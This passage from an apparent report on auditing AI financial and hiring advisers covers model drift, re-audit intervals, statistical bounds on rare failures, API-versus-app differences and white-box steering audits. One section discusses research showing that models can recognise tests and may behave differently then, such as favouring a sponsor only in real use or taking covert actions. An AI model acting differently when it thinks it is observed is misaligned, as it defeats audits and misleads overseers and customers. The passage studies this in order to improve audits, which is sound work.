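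Mistral's premium fell slightly in euros but rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations. The standardised figure rose because the successor model's investments varied much less, with a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000. An auditor who compares two dates should therefore report effects in both units.

### Why Facchini can't name the mechanism

In 2025, Facchini's software did not record which model the provider reported using. Billing records confirm the identity of three of the four original models to within a few per cent. OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back far enough to check the fourth, GPT-4.1, so the only evidence of which model Facchini requested is the code that sent the queries.

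Even with better records, an auditor could not tell from the replies alone whether OpenAI had changed how it served GPT-4.1 or put a different model behind the name. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Version drift is therefore a plausible explanation, but Facchini found no document that dates such a change to the period between the audits. Facchini also developed the theory and the hypotheses about drift after seeing the data from both Septembers, so these results need confirmation from a study planned in advance.

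Auditors who want to attribute a later shift should store at least this with every reply:

- the time, the model name requested and the version the provider reports
- any fingerprint the provider returns to identify its configuration
- the settings, including the temperature and the amount of reasoning
- the full prompt and every retrieved document
- the unedited reply and the version of the software that coded it

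Most of these records help rule out causes. In October 2026, for instance, 162 of Claude's replies broke the required format, more often for founders with minority names (0.73 per cent) than for the others (0.27 per cent). Facchini had kept the replies, which made it possible to recover all 162 and show that dropping them would hardly have changed the results.

The reported version is less informative, as the unchanged label on Claude Fable 5.1 shows. Facchini suggests that future audits alternate between models over time and randomise the order of the pitches, so that a brief disturbance doesn't affect only one model or one industry.

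### A year, a lifetime or the next update

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have their automated hiring tools independently audited for bias, and each audit is valid for up to a year. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be assessed before they go on the market and monitored throughout their lifetime. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a certificate from an outside body lasts up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Neither law covers start-up funding of the kind Facchini studied, so the study tests the assumption behind these periods rather than anyone's compliance.

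An audit result valid for one year would have outlasted three of the four models that Facchini audited in September 2025. On 14 May 2026, the host of DeepSeek V3.1 withdrew it from the service Facchini had used. Mistral retired its model on 31 May, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June. An employer that had commissioned an audit of one of these models could then have used an unaudited replacement for three or four months while its audit result was still valid.

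Some findings lasted much longer than others. The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the main pitch, across ten models and thirteen months. In the October round it was also significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The claim that models of this kind favour founders from elite universities would have stayed true for the whole period, but the size of the preference and the effect of a French name would not have been safe to quote a year later.

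Facchini proposes auditing several models of the same kind, because a bias they share can persist after any one of them is replaced. The results would help a regulator decide where to look, but an employer couldn't use them to determine whether its own tool meets a numerical limit, because the size of the bias differed so much from model to model.

The other proposal is to repeat audits when the model changes. This works best when providers announce changes in advance. Facchini examined the public documents of five model developers and one hosting company, though only one person classified the passages, with help from a language model.

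| Company | Stated notice before retiring a standard model | Notice in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | no retirement in the study |
| Google | none stated | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI (host of DeepSeek) | 2 to 3 weeks | only a removal date found |

None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes. The notice periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time.

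Facchini emphasises that no notice period is as long as a year. A re-audit needs less time than that, only enough to test the successor. The October round collected 194,400 decisions in two days, so even three weeks' notice could be enough for an auditor with the scenarios ready. Unannounced changes are a more serious problem. An auditor who waited for announcements would have known about GPT-4.1's retirement in good time, but would have missed whatever altered its choices before that, as well as the change in Claude Fable 5.1.

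A fixed interval has the opposite weakness. It eventually catches unannounced changes, but may leave an outdated result in force for months. The monitoring study described earlier found an average of 0.86 changes a year per endpoint. If changes occurred at random at that rate, only about 42 per cent of endpoints would go a full year without one. The real figure is probably higher, since the changes were concentrated at a minority of endpoints. Many of the changes may also not have affected the advice.

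The evidence supports combining the two, with a new audit after every announced or detected change and a maximum interval between audits to cover changes that nobody notices. A year looks too long when the audit supports a specific number, but Facchini's three dates can't show whether three months or six would be right.

Such a rule also has to define which changes count. If every update led to an expensive independent audit, companies would have a reason to call their updates minor. Regulators could reduce that temptation by requiring a short test on a fixed set of scenarios after each update, and a full audit only if the adviser's choices have shifted.

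## What can an audit of choices miss?

An audit misses behaviour that its scenarios never bring out, even if it is repeated after every update. An adviser might recommend a fraudulent investment once in 5,000 conversations, or only to clients who write in Turkish, and every choice share in the audit could still look sound.

### Behaviour too rare to show up

Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 independent queries and the adviser never recommends a fraudulent scheme. If its true probability of doing so is p, the chance of seeing no case in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 3/n bound mentioned earlier is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

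(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If an audit runs 3,000 queries and never gets the fraudulent recommendation, the true rate of that recommendation could still be one in 1,000. If a million savers asked, 1,000 could get it. Lowering the upper bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean queries.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, but also advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. An audit needs a similar check on the software that codes the adviser's replies, because if the software detects only half of the bad recommendations, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. If only 100 of the 3,000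 queries came from clients over 80, the bound for that group is 3 per cent.

The bound is weaker when the queries cluster around a few scenarios. If the 3,000 queries were 30 scenarios sent 100 times each, and the adviser either always or never fails in a given scenario, it could still fail in nearly 10 per cent of such scenarios.

A clean result is much stronger evidence against common faults than against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated this for a test of 520 prompts. If a model's failure rate is either 1 or 0.5 per cent, a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by almost 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, it divides them by only 1.3.

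All of these bounds apply only to the kinds of query the auditor sent. Suppose 2 per cent of savers write in a language that the audit left out. The 3,000 clean queries say nothing about these clients, and the adviser could recommend the fraudulent scheme to every one of them. The overall rate could then be as high as

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021,

which is 21 times the bound.

The best remedy is to draw the queries from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some predictions were still far off. For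 example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies but later measured 35.2.

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's records, so the researchers also made predictions from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. Those predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a rare one. But even a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, and the estimates hold only as long as people keep asking similar things.

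An auditor who suspects where a rare failure occurs can send more queries of that kind. Suppose requests for quick profits make up 1 per cent of real use, and the auditor devotes 1,500 of the 3,000 queries to them. If none of the 1,500 produces a failure, the failure rate for such requests is at most 0.2 per cent, so they contribute at most two failures per 100,000 conversations. But concentrating queries this way is worthwhile only if the auditor has guessed correctly, because the other 99 per cent of use then has only 1,500 queries and the upper bound on its failure rate doubles to 0.2 per cent.

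*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes another partial remedy. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to a much larger number of queries. It doesn't account for a change in the kind of query, so it can't help with the missing language.

Auditors can also search for prompts that make the adviser fail. Kaur gives the example of a search that would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed search would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, about the same reduction as 4,400 clean prompts would give in the rare-fault example. Those success rates are invented, and an auditor would have to measure the real ones on models already known to be safe or unsafe. A successful search also shows only that the failure is possible,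 not how many customers would encounter it.

### The developer interface and the consumer product

Many audits query a model through an API, the interface that companies offer to software developers. Customers mostly use an app or a website, which may add hidden instructions, memory of earlier conversations, personalisation, web search and advertising. The same question can therefore get different advice through the API than in the app or on the website.

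In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts to the API and chatbot versions of seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. They used nine sets of test questions and submitted the two prompts in each pair within seconds of each other. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and were 2.1 points more consistent when the researchers repeated a question.

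Some of the differences were much larger. One test described a personal dispute from each side and checked whether the model agreed with whoever was asking. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the consumer product than through the API. In a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 against 91.5 per cent) but worse in the product (90.8 against 93.9). A buyer who relied on the API results would have picked the model that did worse in the product.

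The study leaves out much of what makes the consumer product different. The researchers used new test accounts, switched off memory, and disabled search in ChatGPT and Claude. They couldn't disable search in Gemini, so they told the model not to use it. The gap could be larger or smaller with these features on. The researchers also couldn't confirm that both channels ran exactly the same model. Adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions to the API queries only reduced the average absolute gap from 6.5 to 6.4 points, so an auditor can't recreate the product that way.

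*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) compared shopping advice from chatbot websites and APIs with search switched on. The researchers took 117 product questions from real chats and sent each one three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and, a fraction of a second later, to the matching APIs. On average, only 12.0 per cent of the sites cited in either ChatGPT reply appeared in both. For Gemini the figure was 14.8 per cent.

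Even when the researchers repeated a question on the same website, the cited sources overlapped by only 26.0 per cent for ChatGPT and 29.8 per cent for Gemini. Compared with this baseline, the change of channel, or a difference in the underlying models, roughly halved the overlap. The comparison between channels covers only the sources cited, and two replies can cite different sites and still recommend the same phone.

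There is no standard correction for the difference between a model's behaviour through the API and in the chat product, because the difference doesn't always go the same way. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues held 56 conversations with ChatGPT models about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in the chat product, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires and found that the API versions scored lower on hostility.

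An auditor can run the main audit through the API and repeat a random part of it in the consumer product. Suppose the auditor sends 400 scenarios once to each, and the high-fee fund gets 54 per cent of recommendations through the API and 60 per cent in the product. The standard error of the 6-point difference could be as large as 3.5 points, so a check of this size reliably finds only large differences. Testing the product is also slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, and at that rate 3,000 queries take 60 hours. A provider's terms of use may forbid automated queries altogether.

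New test accounts have no chat history, so auditors can't use them to measure how memory affects advice. An auditor could, for example, fill one account with months of questions about debt and another with questions about luxury travel, then ask the adviser about the same two funds from each account. The two histories would be a counterfactual pair, though an invented history may not resemble a customer's.

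Donated conversations come from real customers and can include the effects of memory and personalisation. But every donor has a different history, so the auditor can't tell what caused a recommendation. Donations are most useful for finding patterns that the auditor can then test with controlled accounts.

Advertising is hard to study through an API. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, OpenAI extended ads in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, and the ads appear in 10 to 14 per cent of sessions with product questions. Regulation may improve access. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which subjects it to independent audits and gives researchers rights to data.

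### Options and questions that never come up

An audit that makes an adviser choose from a fixed list of options can miss the adviser's most serious omission. If a saver has credit card debt at 20 per cent interest, paying it off is almost certainly better than investing in a fund, but an audit that offers only a choice between two funds can't show whether the adviser would have recommended paying off the debt.

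To look for omissions, the auditor can list reasonable options in advance, perhaps with human advisers, then ask for open advice and count how often each option appears. This takes many repeats because replies vary. In the shopping audit, two ChatGPT replies to the same question shared on average only 17.8 per cent of their products, although the true figure is higher because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. If an option appears in none of three replies, the exact version of the 3/n calculation gives an upper bound of 63 per cent on how often the adviser mentions it, so the adviser might still mention it more often than not. If it appears in none of 30 replies, the bound is just under 10 per cent.

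The auditor can then add the missing option to a forced choice. If the adviser picks debt repayment 80 per cent of the time when it is on the list but mentions it unprompted only 5 per cent of the time, the omission probably doesn't reflect a preference against repayment, though most clients still won't hear of it.

An adviser can also fail to ask about the debt, which an audit can't detect if it supplies a complete client profile and requires an immediate answer. In the shopping audit, 82 per cent of ChatGPT's recommendations and 94 per cent of Gemini's came with a question to the user, so the first reply may not contain the final recommendation. A better test uses a simulated client who reveals the debt only when asked. The auditor records whether the adviser finds out and what it recommends afterwards.

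### Influence over a long conversation

An effect too small to detect in one reply can become large over many. Suppose each reply adds 0.1 to the log-odds that a client chooses the high-fee fund. One reply raises the probability from 50 to 52.5 per cent, but 20 replies raise it to 88 per cent.

That example assumes that the effects add up, which they may not. Kirgis and colleagues examined 20-turn conversations in which another language model played the user, and people graded every reply. In the chat product, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often overall but at different points in the conversation, with GPT-4o doing so most at the fourth turn. An audit of first replies, or of averages over whole conversations, would have missed this difference in timing.

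In preliminary tests, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several new turns didn't meaningfully improve their predictions of how often a model misbehaves. But their conversations often already contained several real turns, and they weren't predicting how far a model moves a person's decision.

An auditor can measure how an effect builds up in the adviser's own choices by copying a conversation after 1, 5, 10 and 20 turns and asking the same forced-choice question in each copy, so that the question doesn't affect later turns. To measure the effect on the client's decision, the auditor needs real people, because a simulated client may be easier or harder to persuade than a real one.

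### Queries that look like tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) that language models can tell tests from real use with accuracy well above chance. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so an audit shows how an adviser treats customers only if it treats both kinds of query alike. Suppose an adviser favours a sponsor in 10 per cent of the queries it takes for real and in none of those it takes for tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of the auditor's queries, the audit will report a rate of 1 per cent. Sending more of the same queries would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

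It is uncertain how often a model's awareness of being tested distorts an audit's results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites some experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, and others in which doing so had little or no effect on its answers.

Realistic queries make a model less likely to recognise an audit as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real ones. The rate for test conversations built from real users' messages was much closer to the rate for real ones. A thousand client profiles in one rigid template probably look like a test, so an auditor should rewrite some of them as ordinary requests and compare the choices. If the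 choices differ, the cause may be the new wording rather than the model recognising a test, but either way the auditor knows not to rely on the template alone.

### Looking inside the model

A different approach is to change what the model represents internally and leave the text alone. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, did this for gender and race in four simulated tasks: credit scoring, criminal trials, university admissions and medical diagnosis. A white-box audit uses the model's internals, while a black-box audit uses only its inputs and outputs. ("Steering" here means adjusting a model's internal state, and has nothing to do with favouring a sponsor.)

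The method works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes. The researchers fed each model sentences with more or less gendered language and calculated the direction in which the activations move as the model associates a sentence more with women than with men. If h is the list of activations for a loan application and v is this direction, they replaced h with

h′ = h − (the part of h that lies along v) + λv.

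The subtraction removes whatever the application suggested about gender. The researchers then varied λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2, let the model finish its calculation, and fitted a straight line to the results. Its slope measures how strongly the decision depends on gender.

In the credit task, the models rated 1,000 applicants from a German dataset as good or bad risks. The table shows the effect of being female on the probability of a "bad" rating, in percentage points. The black-box tests either stated the applicant's gender or used names used almost exclusively by women or by men. The two white-box columns use directions calculated from different sets of sentences.

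| Model | Black-box, gender stated | Black-box, names | White-box, first set | White-box, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

Llama seemed almost unbiased when the application stated the gender, but the white-box test found a clear tendency to rate women as better risks. Using names to indicate gender produced an effect nearly as large as the one in the white-box test, which is good evidence that the dependence on gender can affect real decisions. Fin-Llama3, a version of Llama trained on financial text, seemed to favour men when the application stated the gender, but the names and both white-box tests indicated that it favoured women. The white-box audit added little for Qwen.

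The sizes are harder to compare. The white-box figures give the change for one unit of λ, but the full scale from masculine to feminine spans two units. It is also unclear where a real applicant would fall on that scale.

The results on race give less support to the claim that black-box tests miss bias. In the trial task, the only evidence was something the defendant had said, in either African American or mainstream English. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often. The white-box effect was 19.7 points with one set of sentences but only 4.6 with another, so the larger figure is not a safe estimate. In a black-box test that named the defendant's race, the model convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones, a large effect in the opposite direction.

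In the admissions and medical tasks, both methods found little bias in most models, so the white-box method doesn't find bias everywhere. It also isolated gender better than adding names did. In the credit task, it changed the influence of other facts, such as credit history, by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding names changed it by up to 0.07.

The method requires the model's weights and the ability to change its activations while it runs. The study used only open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For GPT, Claude or Gemini, the provider would have to run the audit or give someone else access. The method assumes a single direction can represent gender or race, which may be too simple. It also doesn't show which words in an application caused the effect.

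One objection is that an audit should judge outcomes. An internal dependence that never changes a decision doesn't harm an applicant, and λ may push the model into states that no real application would produce. On this view, the trial results show why the internal measure can't replace an outcome test, because outcomes for Black defendants depended on whether the prompt named their race or only showed their dialect.

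Cyberey and colleagues argue that nobody can list every word that hints at gender, so an outcome test that finds no bias may only mean that the auditor tried the wrong words. The credit results support this, since tests that stated the applicant's gender missed most of what names revealed in Llama. But testing with names is also a black-box method, and without those results it would have been much less clear whether the internal effect mattered to applicants.

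The objection is correct that a finding of discrimination needs evidence that the decisions themselves change, but auditors also need a way to decide where to look. A bank that runs an open model could use the white-box test to find suspicious dependences, then try to reproduce them with realistic applications. If it can't reproduce a dependence, it should report it as a risk, not as discrimination, and keep testing. An auditor without access to the model's internals can still vary gender through names, pronouns and details of a person's life, instead of relying on one explicit label.
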